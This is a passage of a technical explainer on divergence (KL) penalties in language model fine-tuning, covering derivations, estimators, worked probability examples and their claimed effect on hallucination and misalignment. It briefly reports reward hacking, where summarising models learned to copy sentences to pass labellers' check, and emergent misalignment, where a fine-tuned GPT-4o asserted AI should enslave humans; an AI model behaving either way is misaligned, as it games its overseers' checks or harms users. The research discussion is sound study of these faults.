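# Divergence Control in Language Model Fine-Tuning and Its Effect on Hallucination and Misalignment

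## What is held close to what, and why

Divergence control is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model without letting its output probabilities move far from those of an earlier model. Developers usually do this by adding a penalty to the training objective based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most popular control of its kind, present in most implementations as of 2026. Engineers first adopted it to preserve the model's existing abilities and to guard against imperfect scoring of its outputs. More recently, researchers have claimed that it also reduces false statements and harmful behaviour. Whether it does depends on whether the earlier model already had these faults or the new training introduced them.

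### A model as a distribution over answers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.65 and then, after "Can", gives "berra" 0.92. The probability of "Canberra" is 0.65 × 0.92, or about 0.60. Sampling one token at a time from these probabilities produces an answer, so the model is also a rule for answering prompts, which papers on reinforcement learning call a "policy".

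Training changes this distribution in stages. Pretraining produces the base model by raising the probability of each token that came next in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on a much smaller set of chosen answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to begin turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions.

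Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates itself, called on-policy data. A scoring function gives each answer a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several answers a person would prefer. A newer variant scores answers by checking whether they are correct, which suits tasks such as mathematics.

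SFT raises the probability of the training text whether or not the model had any basis for it, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces some of the time. Both also shift the probabilities for prompts outside the training set, because all prompts pass through the same weights. Training on medical questions, for example, may change the model's answers about geography.

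Divergence control holds the tuned model close to a reference model, a frozen earlier model that researchers must choose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the pretrained model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) instead used the model after SFT, as Ouyang and colleagues later did. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used a snapshot from early in SFT, taken after one pass over facts that the model could already recall.

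### KL divergence in numbers

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of answers y, the definition is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL(P, Q) is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of P's probability for each answer divided by Q's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of P and Q, so there are two versions. Forward KL is KL(reference, tuned), averaged over the reference model's outputs, and reverse KL is KL(tuned, reference), averaged over the tuned model's outputs.

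This example compares a reference model with two hypothetical tuned models on the earlier Australian question, with only three answers allowed. One tuned model has almost stopped abstaining, and the other has learned a false answer.

| | Reference model | Tuned model that stops abstaining | Tuned model that adds "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
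| "Sydney" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Forward KL (nats) | | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 0.41 | 0.97 |

For the model that stops abstaining, forward KL is 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.97) + 0.39 · ln(0.39/0.02) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.01) = −0.29 + 1.16 + 0 = 0.87. The large term, 1.16, comes from "I don't know", which the reference model gives often and the tuned model almost never gives. Reverse KL weights that answer by only 0.02, so its term is just −0.06, and the total is 0.47 − 0.06 + 0 = 0.41.

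The order flips for the model that adds "Sydney". Its reverse KL is 0.40 · ln(0.40/0.60) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.39) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.01), or −0.16 − 0.11 + 1.24 = 0.97. The 1.24 comes from "Sydney", which the reference model almost never gave as an answer.

So forward KL is the better alarm for things lost and reverse KL for things gained. RLHF normally uses reverse KL, which is convenient because the training already samples from the tuned model. Kaplan and colleagues use forward KL, computed over the possible next tokens at each position of the training text. (The same two terms turn up in another comparison. Lambert derives SFT as minimising a forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL, but there the other distribution is the training target, and the result gives no distance from the reference model.)

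If the labels in the first and third rows are swapped, the reference model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 1%. The tuned model in the last column has then learned something true, but its reverse KL is still 0.97, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the answers and not whether they are correct. A KL penalty therefore penalizes a correction as much as a corruption of equal size.

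### Four ways for a model to go wrong

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Studies of hallucination usually measure something narrower. Ouyang and colleagues counted invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Because these measures differ, the percentages in the two papers can't be compared.

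Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users intend. Ouyang and colleagues break this intention down into being helpful, honest and harmless. This definition is broad enough to include hallucination, and Stiennon and colleagues write of "misaligned summarization models" that make up facts. In recent work, the word more often means giving harmful advice, deceiving, or pursuing a goal that nobody set.

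Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the input, and labellers liked the results. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had learned to pass that test.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unexplained security holes. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans or gave violent advice. This differs from the effect of training a model to drop its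 refusals, because the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

### Inherited faults and added faults

A fault in a fine-tuned model is inherited if the reference model already had it, and added if fine-tuning introduced it. Emergent misalignment is one of the clearest published examples of an added fault, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions where the original gave none.

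*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) identifies three separate sources of hallucination: pretraining, post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) and inference (when the finished model produces its answers). In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often a well-calibrated pretrained model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts, which are facts like birthdays that can't be worked out from patterns in the data.

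The later paper by Kalai and colleagues generalises the result by comparing the generation of answers with the easier job of judging them. Build a test set, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of it errors picked uniformly at random. Use the language model as the judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

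error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For a birthday that never appeared in the training data there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, and nothing to tell them apart. The misclassification rate is therefore high, and the generation error has to be high with it. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The proof assumes training data free of errors, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem. It does not cover everything, though: Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for hallucination on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic matters like arithmetic.

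They also conclude that a model good enough at prediction may need post-training to reduce these hallucinations. That is in tension with keeping the model close to its base, because correcting an inherited hallucination requires moving probability from the false dates to the true one or to "I don't know", and every such change moves the model away from the base model.

Whether a fault counts as added or inherited depends on the reference model. For example, SFT might teach a model to guess where the base model would have hedged, and reinforcement learning might then penalize divergence from the post-SFT model. The guessing is an added fault relative to the base model, but the penalty uses the post-SFT model as its reference, so it treats the guessing as inherited and helps preserve it.

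An overall error rate can hide changes in which questions a model gets wrong. If a reference model and its tuned version each get 30 of 100 questions wrong, these may be the same 30 questions, or training may have fixed ten old errors and introduced ten new ones. Kaplan and colleagues test only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so every error they count is new. Their measure would not show whether fine-tuning also fixed some of the old errors.

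### Where the penalty came from

The practice has two origins, both outside chatbot research. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, worked on image classifiers that had to learn new categories after the original training images had become unavailable. Ordinary fine-tuning damages the old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To preserve those abilities without the old images, they recorded the old network's output probabilities on the new images and penalised the network for departing from them as it learned. They judged the exact measure of similarity "not crucial".

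The other source is control theory, where "KL control" means pursuing a reward while being penalized for any deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this in *Sequence Tutor* to networks that generate melodies and molecules. They trained a network on data, froze a copy, and then tuned the original with rewards such as the rules of music theory. They did not fully trust handwritten rewards, and they had seen earlier projects overwrite the pretrained network while optimizing for them. Keeping the tuned network close to the frozen copy preserved what it had learned from data and kept its output varied.

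Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a large language model for three reasons: to preserve variety, to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and, on tasks where people judged only the style of a text, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues gave the first two reasons but not the third, presumably because their labellers judged summaries as a whole. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, which was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. They were also concerned about lost abilities, Li and Hoiem's original concern, but addressed this by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) described the motivation for the penalty as "not widely understood", which is unsurprising given how the stated reasons changed from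 paper to paper.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The argument that staying close reduces falsehoods or harmful behaviour came later, and none of those five papers makes it. For hallucination, Kaplan and colleagues write that "constraining output-distribution drift reduces hallucinations", and they present their method as descended from Li and Hoiem's and related to the RLHF penalty. For misalignment, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a penalty on drift from the reference model as a way to suppress emergent misalignment, though a fragile one that can also block harmless learning.

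The strong form of the claim is that keeping a model close to its reference reduces hallucination and misalignment. The weak form is that closeness limits how much of either training adds. Researchers can test the weak form by training the same model on the same data with and without the divergence penalty and counting the new faults. Evidence for the strong form would have to include a tuned model with fewer faults than its reference, and some reason to think that the penalty was responsible.

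The strong form of the claim cannot be right as it stands, because a divergence of exactly zero returns the reference model with all its falsehoods and bad behavior. The penalty could still help indirectly, by stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the training objective or getting worse in other ways while the objective corrects these faults. How much correction the penalty allows depends on its strength and on which behavior the reward or training data encourage.

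## How a divergence penalty works in training

In reinforcement learning, a little algebra shows how much correction a divergence penalty allows. For one prompt, training searches for the distribution π over answers y that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty strength. The first term is the average reward, and the second subtracts the reverse KL as a penalty. Moving probability towards answers that the reference model rarely gives therefore raises J only if the average reward increases by more than the penalty.

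### The optimum

Writing out the KL and moving −β to the front gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), fixes that:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when KL(π, π*) is zero. The best tuned model is therefore π*, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to one. Practical algorithms only approach this optimum. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, as one approximate way to reach it.

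For example, the reference model might answer a prompt correctly 50% of the time, decline to answer 10% of the time and answer incorrectly 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an incorrect answer.

| | Reference model | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 54% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Abstains | 10% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |
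| Error | 40% | 36% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

For β = 1, the unscaled weights are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.368 = 0.147. Dividing each by their sum, 1.606, gives 85%, 6% and 9%.

A stronger penalty keeps more of the reference model's errors. With β = 10, the error rate falls only from 40% to 36%, even though the reward in this example identifies every error correctly. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β are therefore not directly comparable between papers that scale their rewards differently.

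Outputs with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model wrongly answers "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Melbourne" 10% of the time. Both answers get a reward of −1, so at every value of β the optimum still gives "Sydney" three times as often as "Melbourne". The same holds between errors and abstentions if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as it is in much training on mathematics, because neither the reward nor the penalty then favours "I don't know" over a wrong guess. The optimum at β = 1 is then 73% correct, 5% abstaining and 22% wrong, and errors outnumber abstentions four to one, as they did in the reference model.

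### The penalty in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no reward. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. A divergence penalty adds a second term:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL.

The self-distillation loss that Kaplan and colleagues use has this form, with forward KL. If both terms apply to the same prompt, the loss is minimized by a weighted average of the training data and the reference model, (data + λ · reference)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the result is halfway between the two distributions. If the training text always answers the prompt above correctly, the result is 75% correct, 5% abstaining and 20% wrong. If the training text always gives the wrong answer, the result is 25% correct, 5% abstaining and 70% wrong. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's knowledge and its mistakes to the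 same degree.

### Where to measure the divergence

These calculations covered one prompt, but in practice developers average the penalty over a set of text, which can be the training examples, a separate set of prompts, or the tuned model's own samples. A penalty on the training examples opposes the change that training is meant to make. A penalty on separate prompts leaves that change unpenalised and penalises side effects instead. The model's own samples can reveal new behaviour that no fixed text contains, but in reinforcement learning they are normally answers to the training prompts, so they reveal little about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

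Usama and Qadir (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Where Did the Update Go?* Before training, they specified which inputs an update should affect. Afterward, they counted how many decisions had changed on all other inputs, which they call leakage. They used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains and kept some for testing. One update taught a rule that applied to about 9% of the questions. Without a penalty, it also changed 21.8% of the decisions outside its scope on Qwen2.5-7B and 30.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

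Measuring KL on the training prompts forced a trade-off between reducing leakage and learning the rule. At a weight of 1, leakage fell to about 4.5% and 7.5%, and the models still learned the rule. At a weight of 10, leakage fell further, but the models barely learned the rule, and the intended change shrank from 83 percentage points to 2.4 on Qwen and to nothing on Llama. KL on generic chat text hardly helped. KL on unlabelled multiple-choice questions, the format in which the researchers later tested the models, reduced leakage to 1.6% and 2.7%, and the models learned the rule as well as before.

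The same weakness appeared in reinforcement learning. Usama and Qadir made the usual penalty on training prompts 25 times stronger. In one pair of runs, the stronger penalty cut leakage but also removed 40% to 48% of the intended change. With another random seed, the models kept the change, but Llama's leakage was 24.4%, higher than the 19.2% under the weaker penalty. Adding a KL penalty on separate prompts reduced leakage to between 1.2% and 2.0% in all four runs for this rule, and none lost the intended change.

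The format of the prompts used for the penalty matters as well as their topic. Training a small Qwen model on mathematics changed the substance of 36% of its free-form answers to unrelated factual questions. A penalty on multiple-choice prompts reduced this only to 29%, while adding free-form prompts reduced it to 12%. Numerical noise alone changes 6% of answers.

These results have two limits. Leakage counts every changed decision, so a corrected error counts as much as a new one, as it does in KL. The penalty also reduced the intended gain where that gain was small. On Qwen, training on medical questions raised accuracy by 2.8 points without the penalty and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with it.

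### Estimating the divergence from samples

A model can write too many different answers to compute the KL for whole answers by summing over them all. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this KL equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token, given the text so far. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Some programs penalise the sum. Others divide it by the answer's length, including Lambert's example code for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Dividing by length makes the same β a much weaker penalty on long answers.

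At each token, most programs look only at the token that the model actually sampled and estimate the KL from its two probabilities. With ρ for the reference probability divided by the tuned probability, the two common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Treating each answer in the worked example as a single token, the tuned model at β = 1 gives these values:

| Sampled answer | How often | K1 | K3 |
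|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Abstains | 6% | −0.47 | 0.13 |
| Error | 9% | −1.47 | 1.89 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Both average to the true divergence of 0.28 nats, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof that K3 always averages to the true value. Many programmers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The weights affect the KL through both the log-ratio for each sampled answer and how often each answer comes up, but software that differentiates the estimator directly tracks only the effect on the log-ratio. Tang and Munos show that for K1 this gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model.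 For K3 it averages to the gradient of the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL.

That substitution changes the optimum. With a forward KL penalty, the best tuned model gives each answer the probability β · π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the worked example at β = 1, the result is 79% correct, 6% abstaining and 15% wrong, compared with 85%, 6% and 9% under the intended reverse penalty. The relative gap is wider when β is small. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty still leaves about 2% errors, while the reverse penalty leaves practically none. In longer answers, an early token also determines which text the later tokens follow, and a loss that treats each token separately ignores this effect.

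### In the reward or in the loss

Instead of differentiating the estimate, a training run can subtract it from the reward as if it were part of the score. The reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers with a high penalty less frequent, just as it does with answers that score badly. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, while GRPO made it common to put the penalty in the loss.

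*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | No restraint on average; unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient; stable training |

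K1 in the reward also produced better models than K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO arrangement. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not been trained on. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Lower values of β gave higher scores under both arrangements.

Shah and colleagues found that a divergence penalty can also stabilize asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that slightly older versions of it wrote, which saves time but makes training less stable. Their runs without a penalty became unstable, while using either the K1 estimate in the reward or the K3 estimate in the loss stabilized them, with a penalty weight β of only 0.005.

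These results make it harder to compare training with and without a KL penalty. In many GRPO programs, the penalty has a different optimum from the formula in the paper, so a poor result may be due to the implementation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open model, corrects the K3 estimator by weighting each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. According to the report, this removes the bias in the gradient and helps training converge.

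### Choosing the strength

The simplest choice is to fix β for the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues also tried adapting β during training. They set a target divergence, raised β when the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it when the KL was below. An adaptive β makes the divergence predictable, but it changes the trade-off between reward and divergence during the run.

Fixed values of the penalty coefficient vary widely. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in its main GRPO baseline and 0.001 for a language model learning school mathematics. *Euston* (2026), a project to stop a model from agreeing with false mathematical claims, also uses 0.001, with a reward of 1 or 0. Taken literally, the formula for the optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e^1000, so the penalty would hardly restrain the model at the optimum. Such a model stays near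 its reference mostly because training stops long before that point. *Euston* therefore treats its separate test of general mathematical ability as a necessary check.

A very large β can also keep the model from improving. *ARMOR* (2026) took a model at its best point, just before further training made it worse, and continued training it with several penalty strengths. At β = 1, the penalty suppressed every departure from the reference model, useful or not. The paper concluded that a reverse KL penalty was not enough to keep the model both stable and improving.

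The learning rate can also override the penalty weight, β. When Usama and Qadir updated all of a model's weights at a relatively high learning rate, the divergence on the penalised prompts stayed between 0.12 and 0.26 nats whether β was 1 or 10. With β at 10, cutting the learning rate to a tenth brought leakage below 3%. The measured KL is therefore more informative than β, which doesn't show by itself how far the model moved.

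### Fixed and refreshed reference models

As training moves the tuned model further from a fixed reference model, the penalty grows and can eventually outweigh the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes standard runs with checkable rewards as stalling for this reason after a few hundred steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses the problem by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent snapshot of the tuned model and restarting the optimiser, which clears its record of past gradients.

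Resets weaken the penalty because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so k rounds at strength β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the worked example, one round at β = 10 leaves 36% errors, and ten rounds leave 9%, the same as one round at β = 1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and finds in experiments that it holds for the reward model's score. But the true quality of the answers was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β, so how training reaches the optimum also matters.

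Resetting the reference model also copies into it any fault that training has added by then, and the penalty helps preserve that fault. Without resets, the reference model has none of the abilities that the tuned model has learned since the start of training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) criticizes the standard penalty on this point. In its experiments on mathematics, a KL penalty gave smaller gains and more forgetting than replay (training again on earlier material) at the same learning rate.

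Some penalties measure divergence from an even more recent version of the model. *Target Policy Optimization* trains small models from scratch, so there is no earlier model worth preserving, and penalises divergence from the version that generated the current batch of answers. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty limits the size of each step, but many small steps in the same direction can still move the model far from where it started.

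### The implicit penalty in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. It needs no reward model and no sampling, and the program never computes a KL. The penalty enters through the formula for the optimum. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

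So any tuned model can be read as the optimum for some reward, and the log-ratio gives that reward up to a constant. A standard model of preferences says that the chance of people preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant β · ln Z cancels in the subtraction. DPO therefore minimises

−ln σ( β · ln( π(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β · ln( π(l)/π_ref(l) ) ).

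In the worked example, w is the correct answer and l is the error. If the tuned model gives them probabilities of 85% and 9%, their log-ratios are 0.53 and −1.47, a difference of 2.0. That difference implies an 88% chance that people prefer the correct answer when β = 1, but only a 55% chance when β = 0.1, so with the smaller β the model has to move much further to fit a strong preference. A small β therefore permits more drift, as it does in reinforcement learning.

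The restraint is weaker than the formula suggests, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the correct answer falls from 50% to 30% and the error from 40% to 3%. The difference is still about 2 and the DPO loss is almost the same, but abstaining now has 67% of the probability, and the reverse KL is about 1.03 nats instead of 0.28. If the correct answer is preferred in every training pair, the loss also keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever β is, so the difference is limited only by when training ends.

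Lambert describes one remedy, an extra term that keeps the absolute probability of the preferred answer high. Usama and Qadir tried another, adding an explicit KL penalty, computed on separate prompts, to three DPO updates. Leakage was between 1.4% and 4.4%.

### Other divergences

KL belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, which apply some function f to the ratio between two distributions and then average:

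D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(y) · f( P(y)/Q(y) ).

When P is the tuned model and Q is the reference model, f(t) = t · ln t gives reverse KL and f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL. Similarly, f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the Pearson chi-squared divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation, the share of probability that has moved. The two tuned models in the Australian capital example show how differently these measures behave.

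| | Model that stops abstaining | Model that adds "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Forward KL | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Chi-squared | 0.58 | 11.7 |
| Total variation | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Chi-squared divergence is very sensitive to the rise in the probability of "Sydney" from 1% to 35% because it squares the ratio of the two probabilities. It suits a developer whose main concern is behaviour that the reference model almost never showed. Total variation barely distinguishes the two models.

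The choice of divergence also changes the optimum. A chi-squared penalty multiplies the reference probability by a factor that rises linearly with the reward, whereas the factor under a KL penalty rises exponentially. With the chi-squared penalty at β = 1, the worked example ends at 73% correct, 9% abstaining and 18% wrong. At β = 0.5, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero. A KL penalty cannot do this at any β, because exp(r/β) is always above zero.

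In *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), training tries to increase the f-divergence between answers with above-average reward and answers with below-average reward. This divergence does not replace the KL penalty, despite appearing in the method's name. The method uses the reference model through the same log-ratio as DPO. In theory, with suitable choices of f, each round ideally puts all probability on above-average answers, whereas GRPO leaves some on the rest. In the worked example, the average reward is 0.1 and abstaining has a reward of 0, so this ideal update would eliminate abstentions along with errors.

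Haldar and colleagues compared six divergences with GRPO on mathematics, using two models and three training sets. The chi-squared version ranked equal to or above GRPO in all six settings. The KL version ranked below GRPO on both models for one training set. They tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters and did not name a best divergence.

### What open recipes do

The KL penalty remains standard in training on human preferences, but developers of reasoning models have moved away from it. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among the systems that removed it. He attributes the change to longer training runs, in which models needed room to explore, and to the use of automatic checks of correctness, which are harder to exploit than a reward model.

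*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, calls removing the divergence penalty common practice and cites GLM-4.5 and two revisions of GRPO (DAPO and Dr. GRPO). It says that dropping the penalty allows freer updates and did not cause over-optimisation or instability. *Sharing is Caring* (2025), which trains a network of models that exchange their answers, set the penalty's weight to zero because early experiments ran more efficiently that way.

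*Learn from the Gap* (2026) attributes the trend to clipping. PPO and GRPO stop rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction within one update. Clipping is a weak substitute for a penalty tied to a reference model because it limits the distance from the previous version of the model, not from the original. Lambert notes that it also never applies when a program takes only one gradient step per batch, as many do. DAPO takes 16 steps, so clipping applies there.

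Other developers kept the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* uses it to preserve variety in the outputs, stabilise learning and avoid overfitting to misleading rewards, and relies on resets to stop it from blocking progress. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This fits the explanation from reward quality, since the penalty has fewer reward errors to guard against when a program can check the answer.

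None of these reasons concerns hallucination or misalignment. The developers judged the term by training stability, speed and benchmark scores, so their decision to drop it is weak evidence of whether it prevents false or harmful answers elsewhere.

More recently, KL has also been used as the training objective itself. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with SFT and GRPO, then combined their skills in one model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, gives the loss for the second stage as a weighted sum of reverse KLs from the combined model to more than ten specialists, measured on the combined model's own answers. The KL formula is the same as in the penalty, but here it pulls the model towards new abilities, along with any faults the specialists have.

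## What a small divergence guarantees about bad outputs

The formula for the optimum gives the effect of a divergence penalty when the reward is known. But rewards are often partly wrong, and training data can contain harmful material that nobody noticed. A developer then needs a limit on how often the tuned model can produce a bad output if it stays within a given divergence of the reference model, whatever the training objective was.

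### The bound

Take one prompt and sort every possible answer into two groups, bad answers and the rest, by any criterion. Let p be the total probability of a bad answer under the reference model and q the total under the tuned model. The tuned model's probability for a particular bad answer is q multiplied by that answer's share of the bad group, and the reference model's probability splits in the same way with p. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so the divergence separates into four terms:

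KL(tuned, reference) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · KL_bad + (1 − q) · KL_rest.

KL_bad measures how differently the two models spread probability within the bad group, and KL_rest does the same for the other answers. Neither can be negative, so dropping both gives

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(tuned, reference).

For a fixed p, the left side grows as q moves away from p, so a cap on the reverse KL also caps q. The table gives the highest possible q for three values of p.

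| Reverse KL (nats) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 22% | 9.5% |
| A bad output can be certain from | 4.6 nats | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |

The ceiling changes slowly with p, the bad output's probability in the reference model, because p enters through a logarithm. At 0.1 nats, reducing p a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, lowers the ceiling only from 3.7% to 1.2%.

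Training can reach these ceilings. The two dropped terms are zero when training multiplies the probability of every bad answer by one factor and that of every other answer by another. The optimum under a reverse KL penalty does this if the reward mistakenly gives all bad answers the same bonus. The model that learned to answer "Sydney" also came very close to the limit. Its probability of giving that answer rose from 1% to 35%, which requires a reverse KL of at least 0.97 nats, and its reverse KL was 0.97.

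The same arithmetic applies to good outputs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the inequality to calculate the minimum divergence needed to raise a model's success rate on a problem. Raising it from 1 in 16 to 90% takes at least 2.2 nats, so a cap low enough to rule out an equally large rise in bad outputs also rules out this improvement.

Some papers use simpler but looser bounds. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the probability of harmful outputs with Pinsker's inequality, whose tightest form is q − p ≤ √(KL/2). For p = 0.1% and 0.1 nats, the ceiling is about 22%, six times the exact one. A lemma in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) leads to a more convenient rule for rare events: q is at most the larger of the reverse KL in nats and 7.4 times p.

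Forward KL gives much less protection against a new fault than reverse KL does. If the reference model produces a bad output 0.1% of the time, a forward KL of 0.1 nats allows the fine-tuned model to produce it 10% of the time, and 1 nat allows 64%. This matters for SFT with a forward KL penalty, and for GRPO implementations whose K3 estimator unintentionally produces a forward KL gradient.

The bound also limits bad outputs more when the original model finds them very improbable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly. Llama 2's chat model gave the best one a log-probability of about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats. (The paper mainly studies reward errors that are occasionally enormous, which a KL penalty handles badly.) A harmful answer in fluent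 English is far more probable than that string, so the penalty on it is much smaller.

The bound is awkward to use. A developer who can recognise the bad output can sample the tuned model and measure q directly. The bound would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought to test for, but p is unknown for those too.

### Averages over prompts and tokens

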